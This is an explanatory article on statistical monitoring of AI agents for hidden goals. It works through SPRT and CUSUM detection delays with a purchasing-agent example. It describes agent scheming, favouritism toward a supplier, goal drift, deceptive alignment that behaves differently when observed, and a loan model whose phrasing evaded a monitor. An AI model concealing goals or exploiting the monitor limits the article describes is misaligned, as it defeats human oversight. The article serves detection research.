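# How quickly monitors can detect hidden goals in noisy agent behaviour

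## What is a hidden goal, and what is the noise that conceals it?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking a series of actions, such as searching a catalogue, calling a software tool or placing an order. Its operator assigns it a goal. Goal divergence means that the agent's behaviour serves a different goal, which is hidden if the agent does nothing that openly reveals it. A monitor is a procedure, often a second AI model, that reads what the agent did and can raise an alarm. How soon it can raise one depends on how far the hidden goal shifts the agent's behaviour and on how much that behaviour varies anyway. Statisticians faced the same problem in factories long before AI agents existed. An inspector who sees slightly more defective parts than usual has to decide whether the machine has gone wrong or the increase is due to chance.

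AI safety researchers call the covert pursuit of misaligned goals "scheming". *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026, found by searching more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. A single transcript can reveal behaviour like this. But a hidden goal that only makes some choices more likely may leave no such transcript, because each decision looks reasonable on its own. The evidence is in how often the agent makes each choice.

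### A purchasing agent with a favourite supplier

Companies already use agents to negotiate supplier contracts and handle purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Suppose a company tells an agent to buy its office supplies and get the best value. Each order is an episode, which is one complete task and the usual unit of observation. A trajectory is the record of what the agent saw and did during an episode. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines it as the opening instructions followed by every model response and every reply from the environment, in order. For an order of forty chairs, the trajectory includes the request, the searches, the prices that came back, any reasoning the agent wrote down, and the purchase.

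Now suppose the agent secretly favours one supplier and sends it some orders that belong elsewhere. A checker compares each order with the alternatives on offer and flags the ones that are hard to justify. When the agent is faithful, the checker flags 2% of orders, because some good purchases look odd. It flags 3% when the agent has slightly diverged and 10% when it has blatantly diverged. The checker's coverage, the share of the agent's activity that it examines, is 100%. The reference behaviour is the probability distribution of observations when the agent pursues its assigned goal, which here means 2% of orders flagged and 98% not flagged.

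No single flag here proves that the agent has a hidden goal, because at a 3% rate a faithful agent would have produced about two thirds of the flags anyway. Researchers also look for partial favouritism of this kind in real models. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) scores a model's partiality toward its own maker between −1 and 1. A model would score 1 only if it answered favourably about its own company and unfavourably about every other company, on every news story. The study estimates weaker partiality with confidence intervals.

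### Three ways a goal can diverge

The agent may have favoured the supplier from its first order. Its history then contains no faithful period for comparison, so the company needs a reference from elsewhere, perhaps a trusted agent or past purchases by its staff. The statistical task is to decide which of two fixed descriptions fits the stream of orders. Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which adds up evidence until the total crosses one of two thresholds, suits this task.

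Or the agent may buy faithfully for a thousand orders and then change. The monitor can then use the early record as its reference, but it has to detect a change at an unknown time. Page's cumulative sum rule (CUSUM) does this by adding up evidence of a change, resetting the sum to zero whenever it turns negative, and raising an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Agents do change during deployment, at least in simulations. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave language model agents a stock portfolio and a goal such as minimising carbon emissions, then exposed them to news and emails that pushed the other way. They measured drift against a baseline, much as the purchasing company would. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into goal-aligned stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. All four models drifted to some degree. When Menon,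 Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test on newer models from 2025, nearly all held to their goal for 30 steps. However, several of the same models drifted when they had to continue a trajectory in which a weaker agent had already drifted.

Third, an agent may act on the other goal only under certain conditions, such as when an order falls below the limit for human approval. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes conditional favouritism that nobody requested. Its experiments placed eight frontier models under a chief executive whose bonus depended on an income target, and varied whether the company was on course to reach it. The models tilted their recommendations toward the executive's personal interest. Such conditions can hide the size of a divergence. If the purchasing agent blatantly pursues the other goal on one order in eight and behaves faithfully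 on the rest, its overall flag rate is 3%, the same as that of an agent that is slightly diverged all the time.

Safety researchers worry most about agents whose behaviour depends on whether they are being observed. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, distinguishes such agents from mistaken ones using the example of two AI gardeners whose owners both want natural plantings of native species. Alpha has a mistaken idea of beauty, plants imported tulips in hexagons, and enthusiastically explains this to anyone who visits. Beta knows what its owner wants but pursues its own efficiency, so it puts in native flowers when the owner is due and lets the garden revert to grass afterwards. Young calls Alpha's failure goal drift, a term that here covers goals mislearned in training as well as goals that shift later, and calls Beta's failure deceptive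 alignment. Young defines the difference formally using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In goal drift, behaviour carries as much information about the agent's actual goal with an observer present as without one, whereas in deceptive alignment it carries much less when the observer is there.

An owner who visits only occasionally may see similar disappointing gardens and be unable to tell the two failures apart. Young's account is theoretical (it proposes a small experiment and reports no results), and Young concedes that nobody can read an agent's goal directly. Still, it implies that if the purchasing agent is perfectly faithful on every order the checker sees, the flag rate stays at 2%, and observing a million more orders will not help.

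### Where the noise comes from

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) treats the score of any agent run as the joint result of a task, an agent, an environment and a scorer. Each contributes noise, and all four are present in the purchasing example.

Some noise comes from the agent's environment, where prices move, tools time out and catalogue pages get rearranged. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in a grid and shuffled their positions at random. All three models favoured the top row, though they differed in which column they favoured. A supplier can therefore gain orders when its products move to the top of the page, even if the agent's goal hasn't changed.

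The agent's own randomness is another source of noise. Language models usually generate text by sampling, so the same request can lead to different actions. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent configuration ten times on 500 coding tasks, for about 60,000 runs in total. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the same configuration. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small early differences grew into different strategies.

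A change in the mix of tasks can look much like a diverged agent. Suppose the checker flags 1% of stationery orders and 5% of furniture orders, all from a faithful agent. If a quarter of the orders are for furniture, the overall rate is 2%. If the company opens a new office and half the orders are for furniture, the rate rises to 3%. More data will average out the agent's randomness but will only make this shift clearer, so the monitor has to compare orders of the same type. Mustahsan and colleagues also separate variation between tasks from variation within a task, in their case to learn how consistent an agent is. On the hardest questions of GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool use, about 70% of the variation in GPT-4o's results was between repeated attempts at the same question.

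Finally, the monitor also makes mistakes. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test suite for agents that work with images and tools, measured this error separately from the agent's. Full reruns of two agents gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points in the success rate. When an AI judge rescored fixed trajectories, so that the agent's behaviour could not vary, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. These estimates are rough because each comes from three repetitions, but they suggest that the judge's noise is about as large as the agent's.

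### How much evidence one order carries

A slightly diverged agent's orders are flagged 3% of the time, and a faithful agent's 2% of the time. A flagged order therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is its probability under diverged behaviour divided by its probability under reference behaviour. An unflagged order is very weak evidence that the agent is faithful, with a ratio of 97/98, or 0.990. If the orders are independent, their ratios multiply, though it is easier to add the logarithms.

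The average log likelihood ratio per observation, when the agent really has diverged, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Its unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithms are natural ones. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the plain reading: it is the evidence that each observation after a change supplies on average. For a checker that flags a share p of orders from a faithful agent and a share q from a diverged one, the formula is

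D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.02 and q = 0.03, the flagged orders add 0.03 × 0.4055 = 0.0122 nats and the unflagged ones subtract 0.97 × 0.0103 = 0.0099, leaving 0.0022 nats.

| | Slightly diverged (3% flagged) | Blatantly diverged (10% flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a flagged order | 1.5 | 5 |
| Likelihood ratio of an unflagged order | 0.990 | 0.918 |
| KL divergence per order, in nats | 0.0022 | 0.084 |

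The blatant agent raises the flag rate by eight points and the slight one by one point, but each of the blatant agent's orders supplies 38 times as much evidence. Some changes are far easier to detect than either of these. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, the signals that a language model has started to make things up carry an estimated 3.5 nats of evidence per token (a word or part of one), roughly 1,600 times as much as one order from the slightly diverged agent.

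*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), points out that the log likelihood ratio is useful because its average is negative before a change and positive after it. A running total over the purchasing agent's orders therefore falls by about 0.0019 per order on average while the agent is faithful, and rises by 0.0022 once it has slightly diverged. The individual steps are much bigger. A flag adds 0.41 to the total, and the standard deviation of a single step is about 0.07, some thirty times the average rise, so the rise can't be seen over a few dozen orders.

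### False alarms, misses and delay

Suppose the company reviews its orders in batches of 100 and raises an alarm at three or more flags. A faithful agent will set off a false alarm in 32% of batches, and the company will miss a slightly diverged agent in 42%. Raising the limit to six flags cuts false alarms to about 1.5% of batches and still catches the blatant agent in 94%, but it misses the slightly diverged agent in 92%. No other limit solves the problem, because the flag counts of the faithful and slightly diverged agents overlap too much in batches of 100.

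A monitor that keeps watching may catch next month an agent that it misses this month. Being more cautious about raising alarms therefore increases the detection delay, which is the number of observations, or the time, between the start of divergence and the alarm. The corresponding measure for false alarms is the false-alarm interval, technically called the average run length, which is the average number of observations between false alarms when nothing is wrong.

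Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay before a change is detected but makes false alarms more likely. Xie and colleagues show this with a simulation in which the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too small a change to see on a plot. With the threshold at 2, CUSUM caught the change 60 observations later. With the threshold at 1, it would have reacted to the change sooner, but it would already have raised a false alarm at observation 112. The numbers would differ in another run, but the tradeoff is general because a lower threshold requires less evidence, which chance alone can more easily produce. How long the delay lasts depends on the sampling rate, since 60 observations take two months at one a day but only a second at sixty a second.

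### From an alarm to a goal

This arithmetic concerns only behaviour. When the running total crosses its threshold, the company has good reason to believe that orders no longer follow the reference pattern, but it does not yet know why they changed.

In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) describe a test for changes in a model's behaviour. It gives the same prompts to an original model and a current one, scores both sets of answers for a property such as toxicity, and accumulates the differences in an e-process. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that seldom grows large when the two models behave alike, however often anyone checks it. The test can detect altered models within hundreds of prompts. It also has a tolerance setting, because a test for any difference may react to changes that nobody minds.

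A purchasing agent's choices can shift substantially without a hidden goal. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, substantial market share moved between products, and the model went from preferring the bottom row of the page to preferring the top. Sellers can also cause shifts. In the same study, an AI system rewrote product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, and the products gained 2.5 to 6 percentage points of market share on average. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites work in which text planted on web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller and discredit its rivals. Those assistants did favour a seller, but the favouritism originated with the seller.

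Even if the company rules out updates, page layout and planted text, the agent's preference for the supplier may not come from a goal. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss an experiment much like the purchasing case. Researchers trained a model to assess loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or training might have left it with a reflex to write harshly about some people, and we can't tell which from the outputs alone. Smith and colleagues call attributing intent to language models "very underdetermined", because an observer is usually unsure of both the model's beliefs and its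 goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) is harsher, complaining that many studies of scheming use the language of beliefs and desires without findings that support it.

To narrow the possibilities, the company could swap the suppliers' names on otherwise identical offers, or tell the agent that an auditor will read the next batch, and see whether its choices change. If the preference follows the name, price and quality don't explain it. If the preference disappears when the agent is told about the auditor, a simple habit becomes less plausible, though a model can also learn a reflex to the word "audit". The company may not need to know the cause before it takes the agent off purchasing, since it overpays for chairs either way. The cause matters more to anyone who wants to predict what the same agent would do in a different job.

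## How many observations does it take to tell a diverged agent from a faithful one?

Suppose the purchasing agent has favoured one supplier since its first order, so the checker flags 3% of its orders instead of a faithful agent's 2%. Before testing, the company must set the error rates it will accept, say a 0.1% chance of accusing a faithful agent and a 5% chance of clearing a diverged one. It is stricter about accusations because most agents are presumably faithful, and even at 0.1% a company with a thousand faithful agents would accuse one of them on average.

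### Wald's test, step by step

The statistician Abraham Wald designed the SPRT in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019), and he published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). To use it, the company keeps a running total of log likelihood ratios. The total starts at zero, and the company adds 0.405 for each flagged order and subtracts 0.0103 for each unflagged one. After every order, it compares the total with two thresholds. If the total has reached the upper threshold, the company stops the test and raises an alarm. If the total has fallen to the lower threshold, the company stops the test and clears the agent. Otherwise it waits for the next order.

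The thresholds come from the two error rates. With α for the false-alarm probability and β for the miss probability, Wald's choices are

upper threshold = ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.95/0.001) = ln 950 = 6.856

lower threshold = ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.05/0.999) = −2.995.

Every record that ends in an alarm is at least 950 times as probable from a diverged agent as from a faithful one, so a diverged agent is at least 950 times as likely to set off the alarm. If the diverged agent sets it off 95% of the time, the faithful agent does so at most 0.95/950 = 0.1% of the time. Swapping the two agents in this argument gives the lower threshold.

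Since every flag adds the same amount, the company can run the test by counting. It raises an alarm when the number of flags is at least 16.5 above 2.47% of the orders so far, and clears the agent when the number is at least 7.2 below 2.47% of the orders. After 1,000 orders, 42 flags would raise an alarm, 17 would clear the agent, and any number in between would mean continuing the test. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) studies an even simpler case, a coin that favours either heads or tails by a known amount. With thresholds of equal size, the SPRT then means tossing the coin until one face leads the other by a fixed number.

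### From evidence to a number of orders

The average length of the test follows from Wald's identity. When the test stops, the average total equals the average number of orders multiplied by the average step. This holds even though the stopping point depends on the orders, because the company decides whether to look at the next order using only the orders it has already seen. Each order it looks at therefore still adds the same amount on average, which for a diverged agent is the KL divergence.

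The average total is easy to estimate. A diverged agent's total ends near the upper threshold 95% of the time and near the lower one 5% of the time:

0.95 × 6.856 + 0.05 × (−2.995) = 6.364 nats.

When the agent has diverged, the test ends at an average total of 6.364 nats of evidence. Each order from the slightly diverged agent adds 0.002215 nats on average, so the test needs an average of 6.364/0.002215 = 2,873 orders. The blatantly diverged agent adds 0.0843 nats per order, so the test needs about 75. For a faithful agent, the total drifts downwards and ends at −2.985 nats on average.

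| | 3% against 2% | 10% against 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Added by a flagged order | 0.405 | 1.609 |
| Added by an unflagged order | −0.0103 | −0.0852 |
| Average step, diverged agent | 0.002215 | 0.0843 |
| Average step, faithful agent | −0.001942 | −0.0513 |
| Average orders to a verdict, diverged agent | 2,873 | 75 |
| Average orders to a verdict, faithful agent | 1,537 | 58 |

These figures are too low because the calculation assumes that the total lands exactly on a threshold. A flag can carry the total past the upper threshold by as much as 0.405 in the slight case and 1.609 in the blatant one, which could raise the 2,873 orders by up to about 170 and the 75 by up to about 18.

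Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, calculated the exact effect of this overshoot for an e-mail marketing experiment with similarly small rates. Purchase rates were 1.25% for customers who received the e-mail and 0.57% for those who did not. The SPRT needed 2% to 14% more observations than Wald's formula gives, across error levels from 10% down to 0.01%. In return, its false-alarm rate was only 77% to 82% of the nominal rate.

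### Can another test do better?

The alternative that most people would think of first is to fix the number of orders in advance and count the flags at the end. The share of flags in n orders has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the limit must sit 3.090 standard deviations above 2%, and for a 5% miss rate it must sit 1.645 standard deviations below 3%. Both distances have to fit into a gap of one percentage point:

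√n = (3.090 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97))/0.01 = (0.4326 + 0.2806)/0.01 = 71.3.

That makes n about 5,100. The limit is roughly 133 flags, between the averages of 102 for a faithful agent and 153 for a slightly diverged one. The SPRT therefore needs about 44% fewer orders when the agent has diverged and about 70% fewer when it is faithful.

Savings of this size are typical. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) compares the two methods on a continuous signal with random noise, which approximates a long series of small observations. It proves that when both error rates are equal, the SPRT reduces the average sample by between 36% and 75%. The saving is 51% at error rates of 5% and 64% at 0.1%. It approaches the maximum very slowly, reaching 70% only at an error rate of about two in ten million. When the error rates are unequal, as in the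 purchasing example, the saving has no guaranteed minimum for whichever hypothesis takes longer to settle.

One practical advantage of the fixed-sample test is that its length is known in advance. An SPRT can run well past its average length. The company would have to plan for that, for instance by setting a maximum number of orders, though a cap changes the error rates.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error probabilities as low as the SPRT's or lower needs fewer observations on average, whether the agent is faithful or diverged. Wald's earlier argument had ignored overshoot, as *Testing randomness* notes, but the 1948 proof accounted for it.

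A short argument gives almost the same conclusion. Any test ends in a verdict, and the verdict depends only on the record, so it can't carry more evidence than the record does. An alarm from a test with these error rates has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.001, and an all-clear has a ratio of 0.05/0.999. For a diverged agent the average logarithm of the two is 6.364 nats, the same number as before. A test that meets the two error rates must therefore collect at least 6.364 nats on average from a diverged agent, however it reads the evidence. In symbols,

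average number of observations ≥ [(1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α))]/D,

where D is the KL divergence. When Balsubramani put the SPRT's actual error rates into this bound in place of the nominal ones, the test came within 0.8% of it. Designers of medical trials use the SPRT as a benchmark too, and *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) compares the expected sample sizes of other designs with Wald's.

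The theorem has conditions that a company may not meet. The observations must be independent and all come from the same distribution, but a month of furniture orders after an office move would change that distribution. Both hypotheses must also be fully specified, so the company has to know in advance that a diverged agent would have a flag rate of 3%.

If the true rate is neither 2% nor 3%, the SPRT is not guaranteed to be the fastest test. *Optimal sequential procedures with Bayes decision rules* (2008) treats that case as a separate optimisation, the modified Kiefer–Weiss problem. At a true rate of 2.47%, the running total neither rises nor falls on average, and the test takes an average of about 4,900 orders, nearly as many as the fixed-sample test. At 2.2%, the test clears the agent about 98% of the time.

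### Half the deviation, four times the orders

Since no way of analysing the flags can reduce the 6.364 nats, the company can shorten the test only by accepting more errors or by getting more evidence from each order. Accepting more errors shortens it only modestly, because the evidence required depends on the logarithms of the error rates. Cutting the false-alarm probability tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, raises the average from 2,873 orders to about 3,860, an increase of a third. The size of the deviation matters far more. If the checker flags 2.5% of a diverged agent's orders instead of 3%, each order supplies 0.00059 nats and the SPRT needs about 10,800 orders. At 2.25%, it needs about 41,500.

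Halving the deviation weakens the evidence in two ways. The diverged agent produces only half as many extra flags, and each flag means less, since its likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.25. The evidence per order is roughly the product of the two effects, so it falls to about a quarter. For a small rise δ above a reference rate p, the KL divergence is approximately

D ≈ δ²/(2p(1 − p)).

The sample size therefore grows with the inverse square of the deviation. This approximation is rough at 3% against 2%, so the first halving multiplies the sample by 3.7 rather than 4, but it improves as the deviation shrinks. Doerks and colleagues derive the same law for their continuous signal, where it is exact and applies to both fixed samples and the SPRT. Sequential testing reduces the number of observations needed by a roughly constant fraction, so that number still grows at the same rate as the deviation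 shrinks.

The formula also shows that a one-point rise over the reference rate is much harder to detect when the event is common, because p(1 − p) is then larger. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) gives an example from a simulation of cooperating robots controlled by language models. In 45% of the calibration episodes, the commanded separation between the robots fell to or below a set distance. Singh asked how many trials an evaluator would need to rule out a rate of 46%, given that the evaluator must certify a system truly at 45% with at least 95% probability and one at 46% with at most 0.625% probability.

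Telling a diverged agent from a faithful one at these error rates takes at least 22,942 trials on average, and the evaluation had 40. The minimum comes from dividing the 4.623 nats that the error rates require by the 0.0002015 nats that each trial provides. One order in the purchasing example provides about eleven times as much as one of these trials.

| Rise to rule out, from 45% | Least possible average | Average for the likelihood-ratio rule | Fixed sample |
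|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 22,942 | 25,226 | 42,559 |
| 2 points | 5,747 | 6,330 | 10,658 |
| 5 points | 923 | 1,022 | 1,711 |
| 10 points | 230 | 260 | 428 |
| 20 points | 56 | 63 | 105 |

The number of trials needed follows the inverse-square law in every column. Forty trials would not be enough on average to exclude even a rise of 20 points. Some runs would also need far more trials than the average. For the one-point rise, Singh calculates that 5% of runs with the likelihood-ratio rule would need more than 55,946 trials, well beyond the fixed sample. All of these numbers rely on the assumption that the event rate stays the same after the test, which would be false for an adversary that behaves well only until it is certified.

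### Acts that a faithful agent never commits

Some misbehaviour can reveal a diverged agent in a single observation. Suppose the agent pays money into an account the company never authorised, on average once in a million orders. A faithful agent never does this, so one instance is enough to tell them apart, provided that the monitor recognises it. The time to detection then depends only on how long it takes for the first such payment to occur.

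If the act occurs with probability r in each episode, independently, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − r)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−rn) when r is small. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that must equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives rn = ln 20 = 2.996, so

n ≈ 3/r.

By the rule of three, a monitor has a 95% chance of seeing an act at least once if it watches about three divided by the act's probability per episode. For a one-in-a-million act, that is about three million episodes. The first instance appears after a million episodes on average, but there is a 37% chance that a million episodes will contain none. Raising the chance of seeing the act to 99% takes about 4.6 million episodes.

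The rule also limits what a clean record can prove. After n episodes with no instance of an act, the company can exclude rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand clean orders rule out an act that occurs more often than about once in 333 orders, but they give almost no evidence against one that occurs once in a million. Singh uses a slightly stricter limit for a simulated banking agent that produced no security violations in 20 trials. Those trials exclude only violation rates above 16.8%, and lowering that bound to 5% takes 72 clean trials in total.

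Halving the rate of a rare act only doubles the required sample, a smaller increase than for halving a slight shift in frequency. But this depends on the act being unmistakable. If the act occurs once per million episodes and the monitor also mistakenly flags a faithful agent once per million, the company has to distinguish two flags per million from one. It then has to accumulate evidence over many episodes, and with the earlier error rates the SPRT needs about 16 million on average. Since very rare acts will produce few flags, it may be worth investigating each one thoroughly enough to establish whether it was real, even when that is expensive.

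### Looking more than once

The 0.1% false-alarm rate for a test of 5,100 orders applies only if the company checks the count once, at the end. If it checks every week and stops early when the count looks bad, the rate rises, because each extra check is another chance for a false alarm.

The effect is easiest to calculate when each check uses new orders. The six-flag limit gives a false alarm in about 1.5% of batches of 100, so over 50 batches a faithful agent has a chance of 1 − 0.985⁵⁰, or about 53%, of causing at least one false alarm.

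When the company instead retests its whole record as it grows, successive looks share most of their data, and the inflation is slower. Take a conventional test with a 5% false-alarm rate that reacts to a departure in either direction, and apply it at equally spaced points. With normally distributed noise, the chance of at least one false alarm grows like this:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
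|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

The chance of falsely accusing a faithful agent keeps rising the more times a company checks its flag count. Random swings in the count will eventually exceed any limit set at a fixed number of standard deviations, so a company that never stops checking is certain to accuse the agent.

The company can check the SPRT after every order without this problem. When the agent is faithful, each order has a 0.02 probability of being flagged, which multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.5, and a 0.98 probability of not being flagged, which multiplies it by 97/98. The average multiplier is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 97/98 = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1, so the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one pound has at most a 1-in-950 chance of ever holding 950 pounds, because a higher chance would make the average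 holding exceed one pound. The faithful agent's chance of ever reaching the upper threshold is therefore at most 1 in 950, even if the company removes the lower threshold and never stops watching. Tests with this property are called anytime-valid, and some do not require the company to specify the diverged flag rate in advance.

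## If the goal changes during deployment, how soon can the change be detected?

Suppose the purchasing agent buys faithfully for months and then begins to favour one supplier. The SPRT is a poor fit for this case because it assumes that the agent was either faithful throughout or diverged from its first order. The test would probably clear the agent long before the change. Removing the lower threshold doesn't help much. A faithful agent's total falls by about 0.0019 nats per order, so after 10,000 faithful orders the total is near −19. If the agent then diverged slightly, the total would take about 8,800 more orders just to return to zero.

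Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Observations follow the reference behaviour up to an unknown time and a different distribution afterwards. After each observation, the monitor decides whether to raise an alarm, using only the data so far. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, lists uses of quickest change detection, including aircraft navigation, cyber-security and air pollution. The company first chooses an acceptable interval between false alarms, then looks for the rule that meets this requirement with the shortest detection delay.

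### The CUSUM rule by hand

Page's CUSUM rule, published in 1954, makes one change to the running total: it never lets the total fall below zero. If Wₙ is the total after order n, then

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log likelihood ratio of order n), starting from W₀ = 0,

and the monitor raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold h. Take a monitor that looks for the blatantly diverged agent, so that a flag adds 1.609 and an unflagged order subtracts 0.085.

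| Order | Result | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not flagged | −0.085 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | Flagged | +1.609 | 1.609 |
| 3 | Not flagged | −0.085 | 1.524 |
| 4 | Not flagged | −0.085 | 1.439 |
| 5 | Flagged | +1.609 | 3.049 |
| 6 to 40 | 35 not flagged | −2.981 | 0.068 |
| 41 | Not flagged | −0.085 | 0 (reset) |
| 42 | Flagged | +1.609 | 1.609 |

The two early flags look mildly suspicious, but the unflagged orders after them cancel their effect by order 41. With a threshold of 8.54, reaching an alarm from a score of zero takes at least six flags, with no more than 13 unflagged orders among them. A faithful agent rarely triggers an alarm because it produces a flag only about once in 50 orders, and 19 unflagged orders are enough to cancel each one.

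*Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) gives a statistical justification for the resets. It derives the rule by finding, after every observation, the starting time for the change that has the strongest evidence. The CUSUM total equals the evidence for that starting time, or zero if no starting time has any evidence in its favour. The monitor therefore doesn't need to store the history, and when it raises an alarm, the estimated start of the change is just after the last reset.

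### What "fastest" means when nobody knows the change time

No rule is fastest for every change time. A rule that always raises an alarm at order 1,001 has no delay if the agent changes on that order, but raises a false alarm if the agent changes later. Statisticians therefore have to decide how to combine the delays for different change times into one number.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, took the worst case. For each change time, his criterion considers the average delay after the least helpful possible record of earlier orders, and it then takes the largest of these averages. If γ is the required false-alarm interval, Lorden showed that the smallest achievable worst-case delay is approximately

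ln γ / D

when γ is very large, where D is the KL divergence. CUSUM attains this limit. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, strengthened the result by proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal, and not just in the limit. As Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, state the theorem, no rule with a false-alarm interval of at least γ has a shorter worst-case delay than a CUSUM whose threshold makes the interval exactly γ. Like the optimality proof for the SPRT, this one needs independent observations and two fully specified distributions.

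CUSUM's average delay is longest when an unremarkable record has left the total at zero just before the change. Wang and Xie argue that any other record leaves the total higher, which can only bring the alarm forward. The CUSUM delays calculated below are therefore averages for changes that start with the total at zero, and CUSUM will detect some changes a little sooner.

Lorden's criterion may seem too pessimistic, since it assumes both the worst time for the change and the worst data before it. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, takes the worst case only over the change time and averages the delay over all records that have not yet caused a false alarm. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) calls a measure of this kind "seemingly less pessimistic". According to *Online change-point detection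 for a transient change* (2021), finding an exactly optimal rule for Pollak's criterion is very difficult, and in general statisticians know only rules that approach the optimum as false alarms become rare. The limiting delay is again ln γ / D, so when false alarms are very rare, the choice between Lorden's and Pollak's criteria makes little difference to the delay.

Shiryaev's Bayesian formulation from the 1960s treats the change time as random, with the same small probability of a change at every step. Karunamuni and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, summarise the solution, which is to stop as soon as the probability that the change has already happened exceeds a fixed level. If the company thinks the agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance of changing at each order, then after every order it can update the probability that the agent has changed, and raise an alarm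 when that probability reaches 95%. At most 5% of its alarms would then be false, which is easier to explain to a manager than a false-alarm interval. But the 5% limit depends on the 1-in-100,000 figure, and a company deploying a new agent has very little evidence about how often such agents change their goals.

If the assumed chance of a change shrinks towards zero, Shiryaev's rule turns into the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which has a recursion as simple as CUSUM's:

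Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × likelihood ratio of order n.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting times, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* notes that Shiryaev–Roberts is exactly optimal when the change comes after a long period of monitoring with many false alarms and a restart after each. Those conditions fit a company that investigates an alarm, finds nothing and switches the monitor back on, arguably better than Lorden's worst case does.

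### The delay for the purchasing agent

Suppose the company accepts one false alarm per 100,000 orders. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is 11.51, so Lorden's formula gives a delay of 11.51/0.002215, or about 5,200 orders, for the slightly diverged agent. For the blatantly diverged agent, it gives 11.51/0.0843, or about 137 orders.

A finer calculation gives much shorter delays. It treats CUSUM as a series of SPRTs that all start from zero, with the lower threshold at zero as well. Each one ends either in a reset, after which the next begins, or in an alarm. Applying Wald's identity to the series and ignoring overshoot gives

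false-alarm interval ≈ (eʰ − h − 1)/D₀

detection delay ≈ (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ)/D,

where D₀ is the average amount by which a faithful agent's order lowers an unrestricted total (0.001942 nats for the slight change and 0.0513 for the blatant one). The company solves the first equation for the threshold h and puts the answer into the second.

| | 3% against 2% | 10% against 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from Lorden's formula | 5,200 orders | 137 orders |
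| CUSUM threshold for one false alarm per 100,000 | 5.30 | 8.54 |
| Delay from the Wald-type approximation | 1,900 orders | 90 orders |

Most of the gap between the two delays comes from the threshold. Wang and Xie show that a threshold of h always gives a false-alarm interval longer than eʰ, so 11.51 is high enough for an interval of 100,000 orders. It is far too high for the slight change, because a faithful agent would cause a false alarm only about once in 51 million orders. A threshold of ln γ would be about right if every order were a separate chance to reach it. But when each order carries so little evidence, the total barely changes from one order to the next, and 100,000 orders are equivalent to only about 200 separate chances. A threshold near ln 200, or 5.3, is therefore enough. The rest of the gap is about one nat, which the resets save by discarding some of the evidence that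 the agent is faithful.

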